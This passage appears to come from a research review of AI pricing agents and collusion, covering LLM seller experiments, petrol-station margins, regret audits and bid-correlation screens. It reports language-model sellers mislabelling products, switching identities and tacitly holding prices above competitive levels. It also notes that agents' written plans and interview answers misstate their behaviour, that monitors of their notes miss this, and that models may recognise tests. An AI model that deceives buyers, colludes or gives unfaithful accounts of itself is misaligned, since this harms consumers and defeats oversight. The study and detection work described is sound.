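These rates measure what the sellers said they would do. In the market itself, the sellers advertised 26 per cent of their products as better than they were and took a new identity about 11 times per 100 decisions.

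The gap between what the sellers said they would do and what they did is clearest in the final round. When Lei and colleagues compared market rules, sellers who faced only ratings made an average of 10 to 13 low-quality products per round from the second round onwards. They also made at least 13 high-quality ones in every round, including the last. The sellers knew which round was the last because their instructions gave the number of rounds. If all ten had done what they said they would do, they would have made no high-quality products in that round.

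The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. The exit question asked whether the seller would switch to low quality "to maximize your final profit", the goal its instructions had given it. The re-entry question stated that the seller had many bad reviews because of past fraud, whether or not this was true. The value imbalance question asked about cutting prices, which sellers in this market could not set. Only the reputation lag question described the exploitative choice as dishonest, and it had the lowest rate. Asking about the same situations in different words would show how much of the ranking comes from the phrasing.

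The sellers were also far more honest than was profitable. Buyers had enough money to buy everything, and they did, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. Lei and colleagues calculate that a seller interested only in profit would mislabel everything in every round. It would earn $54 a round from nine fakes, while the actual sellers averaged about $12. A reinforcement learning agent would probably have found the more profitable strategy. GPT-4o may have been more honest because of its earlier training, or because it believed its instructions, which suggested that a higher rating might attract more buyers.

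The researchers describe the exploitation as autonomous, but it involved the lowest degree of discovery. The instructions allowed sellers to advertise any quality and included a calculation of the profit from passing off a low-quality product as a high-quality one. Sellers were also given an action for taking a new identity.

A rule change cut mislabelled products from about 13 per cent of sales to 3 per cent. Sellers could now stake $8 on a claim of high quality, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge it. A seller caught lying lost $2 on the sale instead of gaining $6.

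### Sellers that set their own prices

For their main experiment, Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. In each of 300 rounds, each model received its unit cost, the prices from up to 100 earlier rounds, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. It was not given the demand formula or told whether its rival was a computer program. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation.

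The experiment used two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first added that the agent should not take actions that "undermine profitability", and the second added that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices ended above the competitive level of 1.47 under both versions. Sellers given the first version earned close to the joint-monopoly profit, and some charged more than the monopoly price. The second version led to an average price of 1.69 and a profit gain of about 55 per cent.

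The second version gave the model no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with each version whether a lower price would sell more, all 20 answers from each group were yes. The reminder must have changed what the agents paid attention to. A shopkeeper writing such instructions would have no reason to expect the reminder to affect prices so much.

In a further test, the researchers told the agents that profit is better received sooner than later. Q-learning sellers charge much less when they give less weight to future profit, but the language-model agents' average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. The instruction was vague, so a model could follow it while still giving considerable weight to future profit.

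These agents also reach high prices far sooner than Q-learning sellers. At one price an hour, 300 rounds take less than two weeks.

Newer models behave similarly, though not all of them. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before answering. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain 43 per cent. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested cheap models from four companies with their reasoning turned down as far as possible. The market had four sellers, which puts the competitive price at 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price at 2.05. These are the results when all four sellers used the same model, over 20 runs of 200 rounds:

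| Model | Profit gain | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |

The GPT-5 nano sellers earned less than competitive sellers would have. In most runs, their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying.

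Lee's data are good evidence that some of this behaviour was present in the models before trading began. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50, before either had seen any sales. To an outsider, identical opening prices from copies of one model could look like an agreement. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped falling. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time and Claude sellers 18 per cent. The high prices seem to depend more on the models' opening prices and how soon they stop adjusting them than on retaliation.

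Real competitors may well use different models, so Lee also mixed them. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had a profit gain of 92 per cent, higher than either model reached alone. With one seller of each kind, the gain was only 2 per cent. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to keep prices up but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which undercut it slightly and took its customers. A regulator that targeted the seller with the highest price could therefore miss the ones that profited most.

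*Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of shopping agents that use language models.

### Do the agents' notes explain their prices?

Unlike a Q-learning agent, a language model can write down a plan before it acts. Fish and colleagues split their agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned price wars. They used a model to distinguish sentences about avoiding a price war from sentences about starting one. The model represents each sentence as a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. By this measure, 221 of the 239 were about avoiding a price war, and 60 per cent of those came from agents with the instructions that led to higher prices.

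That is only a correlation, so the researchers also changed the plans. They reset a run to an earlier round, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights and let it set a price. Over 3,024 trials, prices were 0.039 higher on average than in the original runs. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by 0.038. Erasing the insights cannot explain both results, because the researchers erased them in both tests and prices moved in opposite directions. The agents were evidently acting on the content of their plans.

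However, the rise of 0.039 is small, less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and joint-monopoly prices, although a plan that lasted for many rounds might raise prices more. The implanted sentence also raised prices less among agents whose instructions already led to high prices (0.020, against 0.058 for the others). Fish and colleagues suggest that these agents were already inclined to avoid price wars without writing about it. If so, someone who read only their plans would usually miss this inclination.

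The agents may also have overestimated the risk of price wars. When a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent with the first set of instructions responded by cutting its own by about 0.01 on average in the next round. If both sellers charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.70 for a round, the demand formula implies that it gains about 0.028 in that round and loses roughly 0.01 over the following ones. An average response of this size would therefore not deter the cut. The pattern is consistent with reward and punishment, as Fish and colleagues say, but the punishment is very mild.

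Searching for suspicious words works even less well across different models. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek sellers mentioned price wars in 53 per cent of their notes and collusion in 34 per cent, compared with 4 and 21 per cent for Claude sellers. Yet Claude's prices were much higher when each model played against itself. About half of the DeepSeek markets settled near the competitive price, and the sellers in those markets also described the result as tacit collusion. Some Gemini sellers got stuck at a price of 3.00, earned less than half the competitive profit and called it a stable cooperative equilibrium.

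The notes can therefore be wrong about the market, as well as about the agent. Lee treats them as description, not as evidence of why the agents acted, and cites Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that a model's stated reasoning does not necessarily reflect the computation behind its answer.

Accurate reasoning would not solve the problem either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compares the causes a model names in its reasoning with the causes its actions reveal. Of the models tested in a market with three sellers, GPT-5 had the closest match, but it still kept prices above the competitive level. An agent can truthfully write that it is holding its price because its rivals are holding theirs. A monitor that looks for lies would find nothing wrong, and one that looks for an intention to collude might also find nothing.

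### Asking the agent, and instructing it

The simplest way to check whether a language model would collude is to ask it. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether it would lead a seller to collude with others if it helped to set prices. It answered no and explained that such collusion is often illegal, although sellers using GPT-4 had reached near-monopoly profits in the experiment. The answer was not necessarily a lie, because it described a cartel in which sellers make an agreement, and the GPT-4 pricing agents never made one.

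The GPT-4o sellers erred in the other direction and said they would cheat more than they did. An interview can therefore make a model seem better or worse than it behaves, and there is no obvious way to correct for this without observing what the model does.

Models may also recognise that someone is testing them. Goldstein's argument that algorithms cannot tell an experiment from a real market is weaker here, because a language model can read its instructions. Lei and colleagues told each seller in its instructions that it was in a "marketplace simulation", and they labelled the interview questions as such. The pricing market is standard in published research, and Fish and colleagues note that models may learn from papers on antitrust, including their own. A model that recognised the setting might price more cautiously than it would for a real shop, or it might imitate the collusion it had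 read about. None of these experiments set out to measure this effect. One way to measure it would be to run the same market with instructions that present it as a real business and compare the prices.

Changing an agent's instructions and measuring its prices can show whether the wording affects them, without relying on the model's account of its reasons. But the result may not carry over to another phrase or another model. A casual reminder about sales lowered prices in GPT-4's market. Lee describes a different experiment, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of sellers chose quantities instead of prices. There, explicitly telling the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but enforcing the rule from outside did.

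## Detecting exploitation from market data alone

An outside authority must detect a violation before it can enforce a rule. Most of the tests in the earlier sections would not help, because the authority cannot rerun a real market without the suspect, force a price cut or search a frozen policy for profitable deviations. It often does not even know which firms use an algorithm. *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a key reason why economists had no evidence from real markets linking pricing software to higher prices.

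An auditor can learn less from past prices than from the policy that set them. Eschenbaum and Meylahn point out that a price record contains only one path through the policy, so an auditor cannot tell how the software would have responded to prices that never came up. The auditor may also struggle to tell whether a price rose because demand was strong or because the sellers had stopped competing. An exchange can scan its orders for sequences that resemble spoofing, but there is no similar sequence to look for when two shops both charge too much.

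### Margins at German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time so that drivers can find the cheapest fuel. Stations and their software can use the same data to track each other's prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the data to study the effects of pricing software that became widely available to German stations in 2017.

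No public record shows which stations adopted the software, so the researchers inferred it from how each station's pricing changed. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the researchers, list four markers:

- how many times a day the station changes its price;
- how quickly it responds when a competitor changes a price;
- how strongly its price responds to changes in the price of crude oil;
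- how strongly its price responds to local weather.

For each station and marker, the researchers found the week in which the behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two markers had their sharpest change within four weeks of each other. For example, a station might go from four price changes a day to nine in June 2017 and, in the same month, start responding to its rivals within minutes instead of hours.

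About 20 per cent of stations met this standard. Most changes came in the summer of 2017, which matches the date suggested by the software companies' promotional material. This supports the method, but the number of adopters depends on the choice of markers. An earlier draft (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*) used three markers and counted about 30 per cent of stations as adopters.

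Comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading, because a station that buys new software may also have a better manager or be in an area where business is improving. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as an instrumental variable. This works only if the share affects a station's margin solely by influencing whether the station adopts. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for the software, whatever the local conditions. By this method, adoption raised a station's margin (the retail price minus the wholesale price) by about 15 per cent.

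The effect depended on local competition. Assad and colleagues found that margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted. According to Clark and Ershov, margins were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where no station had adopted. The 2021 draft reports that, for pairs of stations, average margins did not change when only one adopted but rose by 3.2 cents a litre when both did.

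Better forecasting alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, because software that predicted demand or wholesale prices more accurately should also have helped stations with no competitor. The pattern also partly answers the objection to the instrumental variable that a brand that paid for software might have changed its pricing in other ways at the same time. If those changes had caused the rise, the brand's stations without competitors should have gained too.

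### What the petrol data leave open

The study shows fairly convincingly that competition weakened, but several mechanisms could have caused this. The stations' software may have learned to punish price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues argue their Q-learning agents did. Separate programs may have made correlated errors when estimating demand. Or a programmer may have written a rule to match any price cut by a rival, which would discourage cuts without learning.

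Assad and colleagues give two reasons in the 2021 draft for favouring learned collusion as the explanation. First, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which could be how long it needed to learn. However, managers may instead have needed that year to find profitable settings. Second, stations in these markets became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to respond to a price rise.

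The faster response to price cuts partly follows from the method, which uses a faster response to competitors as one of its markers for adoption. The difference between the responses to price cuts and price rises is better evidence because none of the markers distinguishes cuts from rises, but a hand-written matching rule would produce the same difference.

The researchers also did not observe whether neighbouring stations bought the same software. If the stations did, the supplier might have combined its customers' data and coordinated their prices, which would call for a different remedy from the one for two programs that learned independently. The researchers state in a disclaimer that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand mentioned in the study.

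In the American rental market, the common software supplier is known. Eschenbaum and Meylahn cite a study by Calder-Wang and Kim that linked shared rental-pricing software, including RealPage's, to higher rents during economic recoveries. The US Department of Justice has sued RealPage, alleging that landlords used its software to share confidential information and align their rents, so the case rests on communication between competitors.

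### Comparing a seller with itself

The petrol study needed stations without the software for comparison. An auditor who has no such group can instead ask whether a seller passed up profits that a competitive seller would have taken. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose measuring this by calibrated regret, the average extra profit per round that a seller would have made by replacing each price it used with the best alternative to that price:

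regret = (1/T) × Σₚ max over q of { Σ [profit at q − profit at p] }

T is the number of rounds. The inner sum covers the rounds in which the seller charged p, and the outer sum covers every price the seller used. The calculation holds rivals' prices and demand at their actual values in each round.

Suppose a seller has a unit cost of $2 and chooses between prices of $4, $5 and $6. Over ten days it charges $6 on the six busy days and $4 on the four quiet ones. The table shows its daily profit at each price, given what its rival charged:

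| Days | Price charged | Profit at $4 | Profit at $5 | Profit at $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six busy days | $6 | $36 | $48 | $40 |
| Four quiet days | $4 | $20 | $3 | $0 |

On busy days, the seller sells 10 units at $6 but would have sold 16 at $5, mostly by taking customers from its rival. Charging $5 every time it charged $6 would have earned the seller $8 more on each of six days, or $48 in total. No other price would have earned more on the days it charged $4. Over the ten days, its regret averages $4.80 a day, compared with an actual average profit of $32.

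A cartel member also gives up the profit from undercutting, so it has high regret. Fear of retaliation doesn't reduce the regret, because the calculation assumes that the rival would not have reacted. Regret is equally high if the seller never learned that $5 was better. The audit can therefore detect both the punishment schemes and the learning errors described in earlier sections, without having to tell them apart.

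A weaker measure compares the seller's record with the best single price for the whole period. In the example, charging $5 every day would have earned $300, less than the $320 the seller actually earned, so the seller would appear to have no regret. This happens because the seller knows which days are busy, and it gains more from that knowledge than it loses by not undercutting. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proves that the weaker measure can fail even when no seller has private information. Two sellers can both satisfy it while pricing above competitive levels in a substantial share of rounds.

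The audit has to cover every seller in the market, because a seller with no calibrated regret can still charge too much if a rival has manipulated the seller's algorithm. In that case, the rival would have calibrated regret. If every seller's calibrated regret approaches zero, the pattern of prices approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which each price is a best response given what the seller knew when it chose that price.

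### What it means to pass or fail

A seller passes if its prices were close to best responses for some believable production cost. Even high prices can pass, since strong demand can justify them. The result applies to the seller's record, not its program, so a seller that tossed a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive program would pass if the competitive one came up.

Failing the test doesn't prove collusion. A seller can also fail because it chooses its prices badly, which gives it high regret, or because its records contain too little information. Hartline and colleagues accept that sellers can fail for these reasons. They argue that good pricing algorithms are widely available, so the law could reasonably require every seller that uses a pricing algorithm to pass. This would be a large change in the United States, where courts generally require evidence of an agreement.

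The audit also needs more than public market data. In the example, nobody observed the profit at $5 on a busy day, because the seller never charged $5 on one. To estimate such profits, Hartline and colleagues require the seller's software to choose every price with at least a small probability in every round, and to record those probabilities, its prices and its sales. If the software charges $5 on 5 per cent of busy days and sells 16 units each time, the auditor counts each of those days as 16 / 0.05 = 320 units and every other busy day as zero. The average is 16, which is correct, but the individual estimates vary so widely that the auditor needs a great many of them.

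The number of rounds that is enough for a reliable test is

T = 2 × ln(2k² / α) × (k × P / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest price, π is the smallest probability of choosing any price and α is the accepted chance of error. A seller whose regret is at most r should then pass, while one whose regret is at least 2r for every believable cost should fail. Regret here is per potential customer.

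If 20 customers might buy from the seller in the example each day, its regret is $0.24 per potential customer, so r has to be $0.12 for the seller to fail. With k = 3, P = 6, π = 0.05 and α = 0.05, the formula gives about 117 million rounds. That is nearly four years if the seller sets a price every second and about 320,000 years if it sets one a day.

This bound applies in practice because the test adds a margin of error to the estimated regret and fails the seller if the total exceeds 2r. Even a seller with an estimated regret of zero would need about 29 million rounds to pass. More frequent random prices would shorten the audit but reduce the seller's profit and add to its regret. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is large and consider the method more suitable for online markets with very frequent transactions.

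### Prices that the seller never tries, and costs that nobody knows

A seller might have good reasons never to charge certain prices. In 2025, Hartline and colleagues changed the audit so that it no longer requires sellers to try every price at random. For an untried price, the auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the records. Since a higher price never sells more than a lower one, sales at an untried $5 can't exceed those at $4.

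If the seller in the example sometimes charged $4 on busy days and sold 18 units, the auditor would assume that it could also have sold 18 at $5, for a profit of $54 instead of the true $48. This overstates the seller's regret, so the seller still has a reason to try more prices. But it can pass the audit without trying them if its regret is low even under this pessimistic assumption.

Unknown costs are a more serious weakness. The auditor knows only a plausible range for the seller's costs, and the test uses the cost in that range that gives the lowest regret. In the example, the regret is $4.80 if a unit costs $2. If a unit costs $3.50, the busy-day profit is $25 at $6 and $24 at $5, so $6 is the best choice and the regret is zero. The regret is zero for any cost between about $3.33 and $3.89, so the test clears the seller if the auditor's range includes any of those costs.

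Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 of the most profitable competitive outcome. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the auditor knew its true cost, but pass if the auditor found 0.3 believable. The seller's software used the true cost throughout, so the seller had not lied.

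The comparison with the threshold must have left out the margin of error. Each simulation had a million rounds, and the software chose at random among 19 prices only 1 per cent of the time. With a 5 per cent chance of error, the formula gives a margin of about 150, but no seller could earn even 1 per round. Under the complete test, every seller in this simulation would fail for lack of data. Even unlimited data would not fix the problem with costs, because the researchers saw a similar pattern when they calculated regret from the true demand.

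A regulator could narrow the range by investigating actual production costs or by requiring pricing software to log the costs its users enter. But both involve the kind of detailed investigation that an automatic test was supposed to avoid.

### Screens for auctions

Estimating what other prices would have earned is much easier in an auction with a record of every bid. In a procurement auction, firms bid to supply something and the lowest bid usually wins, so an investigator with the full record can see which contracts a firm would have won with a different bid. In 2022, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues used such comparisons to test for uncompetitive bidding and applied their tests to real auctions.

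Suppose a firm bids 100 in each of ten auctions and wins two, and the records show that it would have won six by bidding 97. If each contract cost the firm 90, it earned 2 × 10 = 20 but could have earned 6 × 7 = 42. A competitive firm would be unlikely to keep giving up that profit. The bids are consistent with competition only if the firm's cost per contract was above 95.5, and an investigator can judge whether a cost that high is believable.

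Hartline and colleagues compare these screens with their own regret audit. The screens do not require bidders to randomise, and they allow a firm's costs to differ between auctions. However, they need every participant's bids, and they consider only proportional changes to all of a firm's bids, such as a 3 per cent cut. The audit needs only one seller's records and considers replacing any price with any other, but it assumes that the seller's cost is constant.

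The screens would be hard to use on shops. Auction rules determine who wins at any given bid, but no rule determines how many shoppers would switch to a cheaper product. An investigator would have to assume a model of demand, and an error in the model could look like collusion.

### Bids that move together

A regret audit examines one seller at a time, and many studies of algorithmic collusion look for prices that are too high. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that both approaches can miss coordination that appears only in how the agents' bids move together.

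Suppose two bidders compete for an item that goes to the higher bid, and each bids 90 half the time and 110 half the time. If their bids are independent, at least one of them bids 110 in three auctions out of four, and the seller receives 105 on average. If they always bid the same amount, the seller receives only 100 on average. Each bidder's own bids follow the same distribution in both cases, so a test that uses only one bidder's bids will flag coordinated bidders exactly as often as independent ones, no matter how many auctions it covers.

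Regret audits may fail here for a different reason. Honest bids vary in ways that an auditor cannot explain, and the audit counts this variation as regret. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, coordinated bidders had no more regret than independent bidders whose bids varied as much, so a threshold that passed the independent bidders would also pass the coordinated ones. They have not proved that this holds in general.

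An auditor therefore has to compare bidders with each other. Honest bids also rise and fall together, because everyone bids more for a more valuable item. To account for this, the auditor predicts each bid from public information and then checks whether the prediction errors, called residuals, are correlated.

Xu and colleagues measured this for 20 language models from 19 developers, bidding in a simulated auction. They ran each model under three sets of instructions, which gave 60 agents. After they controlled for all six order features that the agents could see, the average residual correlation was +0.053 (95 per cent interval 0.030 to 0.078) between agents that used the same model and +0.0001 between agents that used different models. The agents had not communicated, so the most likely explanation is that copies of a model respond to the same information in similar ways.

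The correlation of 0.053 is very small, with one agent's residuals explaining less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in another's. It comes from one of five tested settings of the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are. This was the only setting where the interval excluded zero under the strictest analysis. However, correlation tended to fall as temperature rose, and this trend was statistically significant across the settings. The effect is not universal, since the average for individual developers ranged from −0.05 to +0.17.

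The measured correlation also depends on what the auditor knows. When the researchers accounted for only two of the six features, it rose to +0.110 for the same model and +0.023 for different ones. If bidders have information that the auditor lacks, the auditor will mistake some of their common response to that information for coordination.

### False alarms among ordinary bidders

Xu and colleagues studied how correlated bidders are in a real market using data from Ethereum, a public blockchain that records transactions in batches called blocks. Firms called builders assemble candidate blocks and bid to have theirs chosen. The data covered 77,684 bids by 39 builders over 24 days.

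Many builders' bids moved closely together. Among pairs of builders that shared at least 1,000 auctions, one in twenty had a residual correlation above 0.909. When the researchers shuffled the data to show what chance alone would produce, that threshold fell to 0.050.

Much of the correlation arises because one company can lawfully bid under several identities. After the researchers removed pairs they had traced to the same operator, 5 per cent of the remaining pairs still had correlations above about 0.81. Removing pairs that bid at nearly the same time lowered that cutoff to 0.50. A screen that wrongly flags no more than 5 per cent of innocent pairs would therefore need a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. The correlation between copies of a language model was about 0.05.

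A longer investigation wouldn't solve the problem, because more data would make each correlation estimate more precise without making innocent bidders any less correlated. When the researchers increased the number of auctions from 100 to 3,000 for a fixed group of 55 pairs, the correlation expected from chance fell from 0.153 to 0.028, but the observed correlation fell only from 0.910 to 0.893.

The researchers assumed in setting the thresholds that the remaining pairs were innocent, which nobody has verified. If some of them were colluding, the true threshold could be lower. It could also be higher, because some of the pairs removed for submitting at the same time may have been real competitors. The figures may not apply to language-model agents, since the builders do not use language models to bid.

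### Counting independent decision-makers

Five pairs of identities in the Ethereum data had correlations of up to 0.992 and hardly ever outbid each other. Each pair belonged to a single operator, but an investigator would expect the same pattern from a conspiracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that regulators should stop trying to distinguish the two cases from bids and instead count the independent decision-makers in a market.

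They measured the difference that this makes with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the participants' market shares. It is 0.1 for ten equal firms and 1 for a monopoly. The researchers used each bidder's share of the leading bids:

| How the bidders are counted | Number of bidders | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each identity separately | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
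| Identities grouped by known operator | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| Groups with similar bidding also combined | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

The second row is the most useful result. A market that seems to have 40 bidders is about as concentrated as one with four or five equal bidders. A regulator can establish this without proving that anyone colluded.

The third row is less reliable. When Xu and colleagues grouped bidders by behaviour alone, the index rose by 42 to 143 per cent, depending on the settings. At one setting, the method split one operator's five identities and merged two operators that the labels listed as separate. All the counts come from one day. The operator labels covered only 24 of the 48 builders active in the labelled data, partly because one of the two sources could identify a builder only if it had won an auction.

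Counting also does not answer the original question about shared models. The researchers tested their method for spotting shared operators at a correlation of 0.80. Two firms that used the same language model, with a correlation near 0.05, would count as fully independent. A regulator would have to ask firms what software they use, as Clark and Ershov recommend for petrol stations. Such a census would show how many stations rely on the same supplier, but not how far their prices depend on each other, because two stations can run the same program with different data and settings.
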